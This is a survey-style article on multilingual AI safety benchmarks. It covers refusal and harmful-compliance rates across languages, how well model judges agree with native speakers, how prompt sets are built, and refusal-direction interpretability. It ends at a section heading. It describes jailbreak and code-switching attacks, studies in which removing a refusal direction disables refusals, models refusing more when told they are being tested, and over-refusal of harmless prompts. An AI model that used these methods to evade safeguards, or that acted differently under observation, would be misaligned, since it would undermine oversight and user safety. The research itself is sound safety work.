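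In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests that came with a web page to fetch, and used a model to sort the harmless answers into narrower categories. When four small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the harmless answers in the sample were real refusals. In another 51.5%, these models either declined because of language difficulties or wrote something generic, mistaken or incoherent.

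Harmless requests can also reveal misunderstanding, since a model has no good reason to avoid them. On TukaBench's benign set, the eight models with published results deflected about 13% of prompts in English and 28% in the African languages. Refusals of these prompts were common in every language. GPT-5.2, which has a high refusal rate on harmful prompts, also refused 72% of the benign prompts in English and 45% in Amharic.

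A model that understands a language better may also be more dangerous in it. On the African-authored prompts in Amharic, deflections fell from 50.1% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for Grok-4.3. Most of the lost deflections became refusals, but harmful answers also rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

### The effect of local references

Akinode and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made only by translation underestimate the risk in real use, because prompts with African references got more harmful answers and more deflections. They publish separate results for nine models, which average as follows:

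| Prompt set | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| Culturally adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| African-authored | 22.5% | 20.1% | 7.7% | 23.0% |

Adapting the prompts to include local references raised the harmful-compliance rate by 11.2 points in English and 5.2 points in the African languages. The gap between them shrank from 9.5 points to 3.5, and it disappeared on the African-authored prompts. Local references seem to make models less likely to refuse a request in any language, including English.

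It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from the references. Akinode and colleagues say that their adapted prompts are richer than the originals and not directly equivalent to them, so an adapted request may differ in detail or even subject. GPT-5.2 also filtered the African-authored prompts, using their English versions, so the filter may have raised harmful compliance more in English than in the translations and helped to close the gap.

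### Is Amharic's script to blame?

Amharic was the only language in the test written in a non-Latin script, Ge'ez. Models deflected far more often in Amharic than in Hausa, which the researchers place at a similar resource level. They suggest the script is the main cause. Current systems break Ge'ez into many more tokens than Latin script, which may make a prompt harder to understand.

But the difference appears only in some of the prompt sets. The nine models deflected 7.2% of the translated prompts in Amharic and 8.6% in Hausa. On the African-authored prompts, the rates were 37.5% and 17.0%. GPT-5.2 deflected 1.0% of the translated Amharic prompts and 31.2% of the African-authored ones. If the script alone made Amharic hard to read, the models should have deflected the translated prompts often too.

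The Amharic text of the African-authored prompts may also have caused the jump. One translator per language worked on the translated set, and a second translator, working alone, corrected 293 of the 343 African-authored prompts. The second translator's work may have been weak, or the models may not have recognised local references. Having another Amharic speaker retranslate a sample would help show whether the translation was the cause.

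### Mixing in English

If models deflect because they misunderstand, adding some English to the prompts should make them deflect less. Of the twelve models with complete results for the code-switched prompts, ten deflected less often than on the same prompts entirely in the African languages. GPT-4o's deflections fell by 8.6 points and GPT-5.2's by 5.1.

Easier prompts did not generally increase harmful compliance. The rate changed by less than four percentage points for 11 of the 12 models, and for most of these it fell slightly. GPT-5.2's rate, for example, fell from 12.8% to 10.4%.

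Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. When the prompts contained some English, its deflections dropped from about 60% to 9%, while its harmful answers rose from 2.7% to 26.8%. A test with two labels would have ranked it among the safest models on the monolingual prompts. The size of the change is suspicious because Gemini's harmful-compliance rate across the English sets was only 2.1%. If a little English had simply helped the model understand, it would probably have behaved more as it does in English. The researchers may have collected or scored the two sets of answers differently. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-27B, deflected over 20 points more often when the prompts contained some English, which is also hard to explain by comprehension.

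### Native speakers and model judges

The figures so far depend on GPT-4.1's ability to read seven African languages. Akinode and colleagues checked this by hiring three native speakers for each of six languages. The speakers labelled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful prompts, 1,500 answers in all. The researchers took the majority label as correct and compared it with the labels from GPT-4.1 and two newer judges.

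| Language | Refused (native speakers) | Harmful (native speakers) | Deflected (native speakers) | GPT-4.1 agreement | Gemini 3.5 agreement | Claude Opus 5 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
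| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

The models refused only 15.2% of the requests in Amharic, although Amharic and Igbo would rank as the safest of the six languages if judged only by the rate of harmful answers. In Swahili, the models gave harmful answers more often than in Amharic but also refused about four times as often.

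The judges agreed with native speakers less often in the languages with more deflections, and all three did worst in Amharic. GPT-4.1's agreement there was 57.0%, no better than if it had labelled every answer "deflected". The three speakers chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 Amharic answers, and the researchers excluded these ties when they measured agreement. At least 122 of the other 214 answers were deflections, so labelling them all "deflected" would have been right at least 57.0% of the time.

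Disagreement among the speakers is part of the difficulty. Their labels were tied three ways for 14.4% of the Amharic answers but only 1.6% of the Igbo ones. The judges' errors in Igbo are therefore hard to attribute to answers that the speakers also couldn't classify.

Script again seems to be an incomplete explanation. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, reports that its model judge's agreement with native speakers was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. Those scores are for two labels, safe and unsafe, which are easier to get right than three.

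The human labels are also a reason to doubt the earlier table. For the five models that the native speakers checked, GPT-4.1, the judge, put the average refusal rate in African languages at 65.9% across all the prompts, while the speakers put it at 34.9% on a sample of 50. The speakers rated 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, compared with the judge's 9.3%, and 20.0% of Grok-4's, compared with 9.0%. Akinode and colleagues describe the 50 prompts as representative, but the sample may have been harder than average, and they do not give the judge's rates for the same 50. If the sample was typical, GPT-4.1 mistook many harmful and confused answers for refusals, and much of Grok-4's apparent improvement outside English may be an error. Nobody labelled the English answers by hand, so the true size of the gap between English and the African languages remains unknown.

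### What the safety institutes found

Government safety institutes have compared human and model judges in more languages. The ten-language exercise that Singapore led tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third, unnamed model as the judge. Vij and colleagues report that the judge and the human labellers disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed in no more than 5% of cases in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

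The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as enough. *AfriGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for African languages, also cites such answers as the reason for not relying on refusals alone.

In the Japanese results, the judge marked 41 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, while people marked 81. For the other model, the counts were 11 and 30. People agreed with every "unacceptable" mark the judge gave, but the judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. A judge that misses more unacceptable answers in Japanese than in English would make the gap between the two languages look smaller than it is.

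Judges also miss refusals. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers tended to avoid a blunt "no", which the institutes attribute to politeness norms. In Farsi, a model might explain the problem before declining, but the judge usually detected a refusal only if it came at the start. It also missed a Swahili refusal that opened with the words for "Sorry, I can't". The judge could be inconsistent about content too, rejecting a Farsi story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition but accepting a similar English one in which the hero had a Western name.

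A later exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment system. The two model judges disagreed with people far more often here. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23% and 28%. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people.

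Judging an agent is harder, because a judge has to follow a series of actions as well as the final answer. The labelling procedure had also changed. In the earlier exercise, at least some human labellers could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In the later one, the organisers kept the verdicts separate.

The ranking of the languages also changed. Swahili had one of the lowest disagreement rates in the first exercise and one of the highest in the second. A judge's reliability in a language on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its reliability in that language on another.

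### Translate, judge directly or ask people

Translating answers into English lets researchers read them themselves or use a judge in the language they know best. Most of the 2023 experiments did this. But translation can make nonsense look meaningful. Vij and colleagues print a Telugu answer that was too garbled to translate properly, along with an estimated English version that reads like a slightly odd biography of a film star. A judge who saw only the English might call the answer false or irrelevant, but would not know that a Telugu speaker could not understand the original.

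The choice of translation system can also affect the label. Nawal and colleagues compared labels for answers in the original lower-resource language and in English translation, and the two matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers. When they added a second translation system for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched for only 60.3% to 85.5%. These figures measure consistency, so matching labels could still be wrong.

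Judging an answer in its original language avoids translation errors but requires a judge that reads the language well. Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's harm scores, on a five-point scale, with those of one native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4o and the native speaker gave the same score to 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The decline is modest, but no native speakers did this check for Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, where a judge is more likely to struggle.

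Researchers often skip this kind of checking. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges for several languages or for low-resource ones, including four papers on safety or toxicity. It found that researchers tended to trust the judge too much, and that only one paper combined the verdicts of several different judges.

Panels of native speakers are the best available standard, but they are imperfect. Four Korean reviewers in the joint exercise often disagreed, and one person sometimes changed a label on a second reading. Panels also expose people to unpleasant material and cost more. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.20 per label, so three labels for each of their 1,500 answers cost about $900. At the same rate, labelling all of the roughly 52,000 answers behind their main African results would have cost about $31,000. That is a lot for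 a university group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

A cheaper option is to let a model label everything and have people check a random sample. If the judge marks a share u of the answers unsafe, the corrected rate is

u × p + (1 − u) × m

where p is the share of "unsafe" labels that people confirm and m is the share of "safe" labels that they overturn. In the Japanese test, p was 1 for both models, since people confirmed every unacceptable label. But they overturned 40 of 359 acceptable labels for the first model (11.1%) and 19 of 389 for the second (4.9%). Applying the first model's correction to the second would have put its rate of unacceptable answers at 13.6%, when the true figure was 7.5%. The sample therefore has to cover each model separately, as well as each language.

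## Do translated prompts read like requests from real users?

Even with perfect labels, a refusal score measures only how a model responds to the prompts in the test. Translated prompts usually ask about American subjects in formal language, and they don't mix languages. Several research groups have built prompt sets from local material, which cover harms that English benchmarks miss. It is less clear that these prompts sound like real requests, because the groups relied mostly on native speakers' judgement or forum posts and hardly used records of what people ask chatbots.

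### What translation leaves out

For some harms, there are no English prompts to translate. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven categories specific to the country, including regional separatism, supernatural beliefs and misreadings of Pancasila, the national philosophy. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point out that none of the seven appears in either of two widely used lists of harms, one from the industry group MLCommons and the other from Llama Guard.

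Laws and taboos can make even local people disagree about whether a prompt is safe. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked Thai annotators about criticism of the royal family, which some considered safe and others unsafe. Insulting the family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but strikes some people as inappropriate. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", for such cases. A translated prompt about criticising an American president would not have raised this problem.

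Slurs also vary by culture. AfriHate is a hate-speech dataset of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, collected using keywords specific to each culture. A translated list of English slurs would probably have missed many local ones.

Idioms can make harmless speech look dangerous. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks. Speakers of Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, use it to vent frustration, but most of the safety filters in the study treated it as a serious sign of self-harm.

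Most translations are also in the standard written language. Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in three regional languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Prompts written directly in a language can have the same limitation. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) acknowledge that the prompts in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, which were written in Standard Albanian, lack slang and the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk.

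Many people in Kazakhstan mix Kazakh and Russian in one sentence. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) includes mixed versions of 500 questions that already existed in both languages. Other tests mix languages as a form of attack. CSRT, for example, puts several languages into a single query, which few people would do in ordinary life, so its high attack success rate is weak evidence about how models respond to bilingual users. TukaBench's more natural mixtures of English and one African language barely changed harmful compliance for most models.

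CSRT showed how a defence can hurt bilingual speakers. It tested a type of filter that blocks text a model rates as statistically unusual. The filter blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones.

### Ways to build a prompt set

Each way of making a prompt keeps something constant and gives something up.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
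| Machine translation | the English scenario, with a match for every prompt | idiom, tone and sometimes the harmful meaning | AdvBench in twelve languages |
| Human translation | the same scenario, with fewer errors | local subjects and ways of asking | MultiJail |
| Localization | the purpose of the request and the type of harm | an exact English match | most of Qorǵau |
| Native writing | the language and local knowledge of the writer | a ready-made English match | AlbanianLLMSafety |
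| Collection from forums | words that people really used | the setting, since the writers were addressing other people | part of RabakBench |
| Collection from chatbot logs | real requests to a model | control over topics, and anyone who does not use that chatbot | WildChat |

Machine translation is cheap, but translation models may refuse to translate harmful text. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* describes translating 620 English items, some of them harmful, into 11 languages. The first attempt failed for 978 of the 6,820 translations, or 14%. Some of the failures were missing messages or broken formatting, but in a pilot the translation models had also produced what looked like refusals. After repeated repairs, four gaps remained, and an automatic check of the wider collection found that 1.2% of the supposed translations were still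 in English.

If researchers drop the prompts a model refuses to translate without reporting it, the test may lose its most harmful prompts in some languages but not others. Translation models can also soften a prompt without refusing it. Mustafa and Wu mention that ChatGPT sometimes altered unsafe answers when translating them for SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark.

Human revision helps a lot. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) checked 500 items each in Bengali and Malay and found errors in 71% of a language model's raw Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After the model revised its translations and people corrected them, the rates fell to 12% and 3%.

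Localization can be superficial. CultureGuard, another multilingual dataset, replaces the American Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but keeps the same Western list of harms. Goloburda and colleagues went further. They translated 3,042 questions from a Chinese benchmark into English and then into Kazakh and Russian, and adapted the details to Kazakhstan. The names Daisy and John became Aizhan and Nurlan, and questions about Chinese dynasties became questions about Kazakh history. They then wrote 1,062 new questions about Kazakhstan and, because many people there follow Russian media, 597 about Russia.

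Adapting prompts well, or having native speakers write them, takes a lot of money and work. The professionals who adapted RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour. Building AfriHate took more than 20 institutions. The resulting text can also be harder to label. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that model judges had difficulty with the subtler content in RTP-LX, such as bias and microaggressions.

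### Six sets with local material

The sets below all contain prompts or text that go beyond translated English, but in very different proportions.

| Set | Size | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Aya red-teaming | about 8,000 prompts in eight languages | people who composed them directly in each language |
| LinguaSafe | 45,000 entries in 12 languages | English datasets, translated or adapted, plus forums and social media |
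| RabakBench | 1,341 items in each of four languages | Singlish forum comments and model-generated text, then machine translation |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers in seven South-East Asian languages and English | translated English sets, native writers, and templates about local taboos |
| XL-SafetyBench | 5,500 test cases for ten countries | language models, with native speakers choosing the best drafts |
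| AlbanianLLMSafety | 2,951 prompts | native writing |

Aya labels each harm as global, meaning that people everywhere recognise it, or local, meaning that it depends on a particular culture or place. Researchers can use the labels to check whether a model that refuses prompts about global harms also recognises local ones, which a single average would not show.

LinguaSafe (Ning et al.) gives each model a vulnerability score, where lower is safer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, although LinguaSafe classes Thai and Hungarian at the same resource level. The entries are not identical across languages, so some of the difference in scores may come from the entries.

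They also used Llama Guard 3 and another safety model to pick out harmful posts for the native material, so the set may lack local harms that these models fail to recognise. On RabakBench's Malay text, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of only 52.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About a fifth of RabakBench's items came from attempts to fool Llama Guard and four other filters, which makes it a tough test, but the score still suggests that Llama Guard misses much of the harmful content in Malay.

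RabakBench tests safety filters rather than a chatbot's own refusals. Chua and colleagues ran 13 filters on the same items in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard's F1 score fell from 78.9 in Singlish to 2.3 in Tamil, and the score for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 66.5 in Singlish to 0.6 in Chinese. Bad translation cannot explain most of WildGuard's drop, since another filter, Qwen3Guard, scored 83.3 on the same Tamil text.

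SEA-SafeguardBench also mainly tests filters. Tasawong and colleagues found that scores for classifying prompts were on average 5 to 6 points lower in the South-East Asian languages than in English. Mentions of local landmarks, festivals and public figures made little difference when a prompt's intent was clear. On prompts about local taboos, scores fell by about 36 points in both English and the regional languages.

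The equal drop suggests that the filters lacked knowledge of the taboos, whatever the language. But the researchers' measure also tends to fall when fewer items are harmful. Many of the taboo prompts are labeled "sensitive", which the researchers counted as safe, so this may account for some of the 36 points.

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models on XL-SafetyBench. On average, the attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates. These rates are much higher than for bare requests because an attacking model had put each harmful request in a jailbreak wrapper. Success rates varied far more between models than between countries, from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

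A second part of XL-SafetyBench checks whether models notice a cultural problem that the user has not asked about. In Türkiye, for example, throwing away bread is disrespectful, and a user might mention planning to do so while asking for help with something larger. The models recognised such problems in 83.2% of short, direct queries but only 49.9% of the longer scenarios. The difference shows how much the setting of a request can matter even when the underlying issue is the same, although this part does not test refusal.

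AlbanianLLMSafety has no model results yet. It is a resource for future tests.

### What 37 benchmarks leave out

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general ability. Eight of the 37 consist entirely of native material, two entirely of translations from English and two entirely of synthetic text. The other 25 are mixtures.

Mustafa and Wu nevertheless call translation from English the dominant method. The mixtures partly support this. For example, 77% of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training samples are machine translations. The count of two fully translated benchmarks may also be too low. All of MultiJail's non-English prompts are translations, but the review's scoring table gives it the middle mark for native data, which is meant for mixtures.

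The scores are fairly subjective. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them. They gave the same mark 51% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.43 overall and only 0.21 for native data. They then settled the disagreements and tightened the definitions.

Some of the gaps they found are large enough to survive a few disputed marks. Of the 27 safety benchmarks:

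- 18 make no allowance for dialect or code-switching;
- seven do not assess over-refusal at all, and only five measure it systematically;
- seven focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks;
- one, S-Eval, reports use in a live commercial setting.

The review is less convincing when it argues that culturally grounded prompts expose failures that other prompts miss. One of its examples is FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on ideas such as harmony and benevolence. ChatGPT failed on 53% of FLAMES prompts, but on only 1.6% and 3.1% of those in two other Chinese benchmarks. FLAMES also uses more adversarial wording, which could explain much of the difference.

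Gaikwad similarly argues that rates from machine-translated prompts are a lower bound on the real problem. This claim is too strong as a general rule, since Neuwinger and colleagues found that localizing prompts made some models less safe and others safer.

### Who decides what sounds real?

The best way to check whether a prompt is realistic would be to compare it with requests that people have actually sent to chatbots. The teams that built these prompt sets used other checks.

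Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers think of 1,338 cultural topics and write safe and unsafe prompts about them. They call this part of their benchmark "in-the-wild", a term that usually means data from real use. For XL-SafetyBench, models generated the drafts and two native speakers per country ranked them. Its example about *jeonse*, the Korean lump-sum lease, is accurate about Korean housing, but the writer opens by announcing a plan to steal tenants' money, which real fraudsters would probably state less openly.

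LinguaSafe and RabakBench contain text that people posted online. But as Tasawong and colleagues point out, RabakBench's forum comments come from people talking to each other. An insult on a forum is harmful in itself, while a chatbot user is more likely to ask for one. Chua and colleagues therefore turned some of the comments into instructions, which made them more like requests but less like the original posts.

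Zaghouani and colleagues wanted their prompts to be short questions, commands and statements that someone might plausibly type. The prompts average 8.7 tokens. A project manager checked that each one fitted its category, but they report no comparison with real Albanian requests.

Native speakers can reliably spot a clumsy translation, but they are less able to judge how strangers word harmful requests in private. For example, Faruna thought folklore was a natural setting for requests in West African languages, while Zaghouani and colleagues thought short, plain prompts were natural. Both could be right about their own languages, but neither has shown it with data from users.

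WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot, is the main exception. *Scaling Multilingual Safety* uses 370 of its English conversations, chosen partly by their moderation scores, and translates them into 11 languages. The originals show how some English speakers write to a chatbot, but a Bengali speaker may phrase a request quite differently from a Bengali translation of an English one.

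AI companies could do a better check because they hold logs in many languages. They could take requests that people have flagged as harmful, remove personal details, and compare them with benchmark prompts for length, dialect, code-switching and directness. Native speakers could then try to guess which requests came from real users. The sample would need to include some harmful requests that the company's filters missed. Otherwise, requests written in Albanian slang that the filters don't recognize, for example, would be left out of the comparison.

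### The missing English twin

XL-SafetyBench has no English counterparts for its Korean prompts, and its Korean and American prompts differ in country and subject as well as language. The 18-point difference in attack success between the two countries therefore does not measure how much less safe the models are in Korean.

Qorǵau has a milder version of the same problem. Goloburda and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave safe answers to 95.8% of the Kazakh questions and 87.6% of the Russian ones, which is surprising because Russian has far more text online. But the Russian set also includes the 597 questions about Russia. If GPT-4o was equally safe in both languages on the shared questions, the gap would require unsafe answers to about 64% of the Russia questions. The extra questions may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

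One solution is to translate in the other direction. A native Korean prompt can have an English version, just as an English prompt can have a Korean one. With both pairs, researchers can separate the effect of the language from that of the subject. Suppose a model gives these shares of unsafe answers:

| Prompts | In English | In Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Written in the United States | 5% | 10% |
| Written in South Korea | 15% | 20% |

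Comparing only the original versions gives a gap of 15 points, from 5% to 20%. In the full table, language accounts for five of those points and the different prompts for the other ten. Those ten points could come from Korean subjects that models handle badly or from harder requests.

Tasawong and colleagues come close to this design by pairing every South-East Asian prompt with an English version. Zaghouani and colleagues also supply English versions, but these are unedited Google Translate output and may get Albanian idioms wrong. TukaBench's African-authored prompts were first written in English, so they are easy to compare with English versions but less clearly native.

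### Does a model behave better when it knows it is being tested?

A stilted prompt could also make a model suspect that it is being tested and refuse a request it would have answered for an ordinary user. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studied part of this question in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada.

The study used 199 harmful prompts, which Claude Opus had translated from English, and 200 harmless ones. Each prompt followed one of five short introductions. The plainest said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The most explicit added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation and that unsafe answers would count as failures. Four open models, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and the Indian model Sarvam-M, produced 47,880 answers in all. The table shows average refusal rates for the four models.

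| | Harmful prompts, plain | Harmful prompts, told of a test | Harmless prompts, plain | Harmless prompts, told of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.8% | 88.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| Five Indian languages | 75.0% | 89.4% | 6.9% | 11.3% |

Telling the models about the test made every model refuse more harmful prompts in every language. Refusals rose by about 14 points in the Indian languages and 11 in English, which closed the small gap between them. The models also became more cautious with harmless prompts, particularly in the Indian languages.

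But besides revealing a test, the explicit introduction says that unsafe answers count as failures, which is practically an instruction to refuse. Garg and colleagues' comparison of two milder introductions is more informative. Both said that the answers would be logged, one for product improvement and the other for review by an AI safety team. The safety-review introduction raised refusals by 4.6 points more than the other (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7). But it also mentioned usage policies, so it may have raised refusals by bringing up the rules rather than by suggesting a test.

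The labels are less certain in Telugu, where a native speaker agreed with the model judge on only 78.8% of the answers checked. The effects were similar overall with a second model judge, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the main result.

The study shows that these models refuse more when someone tells them about a test, but it did not vary the wording of the requests, so it cannot show whether the models recognise a translated benchmark prompt as a test. Researchers could put the same request to a model in stiff and in natural Hindi, with no introduction, and see whether it refuses the stiff version more often. If it does, translated benchmarks make models look safer than they are for people who write naturally.

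## Why does refusal learned in English weaken in other languages?

The usual explanation is that a model learns languages and refusal at different stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge amount of text in many languages. Developers then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, mostly with English examples. A model may therefore know enough Swahili to answer a harmful request but have seen hardly any refusals in Swahili.

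On this account, refusal should weaken most in languages that are rare in training but that the model can still follow, and it usually does. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

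A shortage of refusal examples in a language may not fully explain why models refuse less often in it. If it did, models that had mostly seen English refusals should fail in Spanish and Russian too. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Llama failed to refuse 1.9% of the prompts in English, 2.4% in Spanish, 3.8% in Russian and 82.9% in Yoruba. Either refusal carried over from English to Spanish and Russian, or Meta's safety training covered those languages. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data to determine which.

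The account also doesn't predict that Llama would fail to refuse 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese but 9.1% in Polish, when both languages have plenty of text online, or that Grok and DeepSeek models would be less safe in English than in Bengali, as Zhang and colleagues found. Nor does it explain whether a model fails to recognise that a request is harmful, or recognises the harm and answers anyway. The answers look the same in both cases, so researchers have examined the internal states of open models.

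### The refusal direction

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in 3,584-dimensional space, where prompts that have something in common tend to lie in the same region.

To find the refusal direction, they choose a layer and a token near the end of the prompt, record the points for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

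r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

This difference of means is an arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. A prompt's projection is how far it lies along the arrow:

s(x) = h(x) · r / |r|

where h(x) is the point for prompt x and |r| is the arrow's length. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that in English the arrow does more than mark harmful prompts. When the researchers removed it from the internal states of chat models, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones.

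An invented example, with two numbers per prompt instead of 3,584, shows how a model can detect harm and still not refuse. Suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0) in every language, harmful English prompts average (6, 8), and the model refuses when a prompt's projection onto the arrow between those averages is above 6. The arrow is (6, 8), with length 10, so the projection of any point (a, b) is 0.6a + 0.8b.

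| Average harmful prompt | Position | Distance from harmless prompts | Projection onto the English arrow | Refused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Language A | (8, 0) | 8 | 4.8 | no |
| Language B | (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | no |

In language A, the model's internal states clearly separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, but much of the separation is in a direction that has no effect on refusal. In language B, harmful prompts lie in the same direction as in English, but not far enough along it to trigger refusal. If harmful prompts in a third language stayed close to (0, 0), the model would not have detected the harm at all. Real models have no such sharp threshold, but these are the main possibilities the studies try to distinguish.

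### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues tested whether the English arrow also controls refusal in other languages. They used Google Translate to put harmful prompts from AdvBench and two other English sets, along with ordinary harmless instructions, into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They calculated the arrow from 128 harmful and 128 harmless English prompts, removed it from models in the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and ran the prompts in all 14 languages. WildGuard labelled each answer as refusal or compliance, after translation into English where necessary.

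Removing the English arrow made the models refuse far less in every language they had handled safely. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B had already failed to refuse 57% of the prompts, the share rose to 87%. In three models, removing an arrow calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts brought the share of unrefused prompts close to 90% or higher across the other languages. Adding an arrow increased refusals. With the English arrow added, Gemma refused everything in most languages, and its share of unrefused prompts in Yoruba fell from 58% to 28%.

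These results are strong because the researchers changed the models' internal states and saw the answers change. Much the same mechanism seems to produce refusals in Thai and in English. The arrows for different languages were also roughly parallel, judging by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. In the invented example, language B's arrow has a cosine similarity of 1 with the English arrow, and language A's has 0.6.

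The distance between harmful and harmless prompts did differ across languages. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages. The prompts that the models failed to refuse lay between the two clusters. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal fails because the separation is weak, as in language B.

Wang and colleagues' measure of separation is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse in a given language, though. They used the silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it failed to refuse 82.9% of the prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues say Yoruba's score is raised by its harmful prompts forming a compact cluster, which may be right.

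Two features of the study also favour a universal result. Yoruba, the only one of the 14 languages with very little text online, was the exception, because arrows calculated from Yoruba prompts had much less effect on refusal in most other languages. Before calculating each language's arrow, the researchers also discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. This is reasonable for studying refusal, but it means the arrows describe only the prompts on which refusal was working.

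Other groups have found shared mechanisms in smaller parts of the models. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) identified connected neurons, the individual units of a network, that mattered for refusal both in English and in each of nine other languages. When they replaced these neurons' activity in Qwen3-8B with its average on harmless prompts, the rate of harmful answers to translated AdvBench prompts rose from 33% to 92%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections changed the rate by less than one percentage point. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the activity of the shared neurons raised the rate from 31% to 53%. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on single neurons shared with English.

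Closely related languages may share more safety neurons. In a model that handles images as well as text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found that French, Spanish and German shared about 55% to 60% of their safety neurons, while Chinese and European languages shared 30% to 40%. Chinese text is plentiful, so the amount of training data can't be the whole explanation.

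### Four African languages

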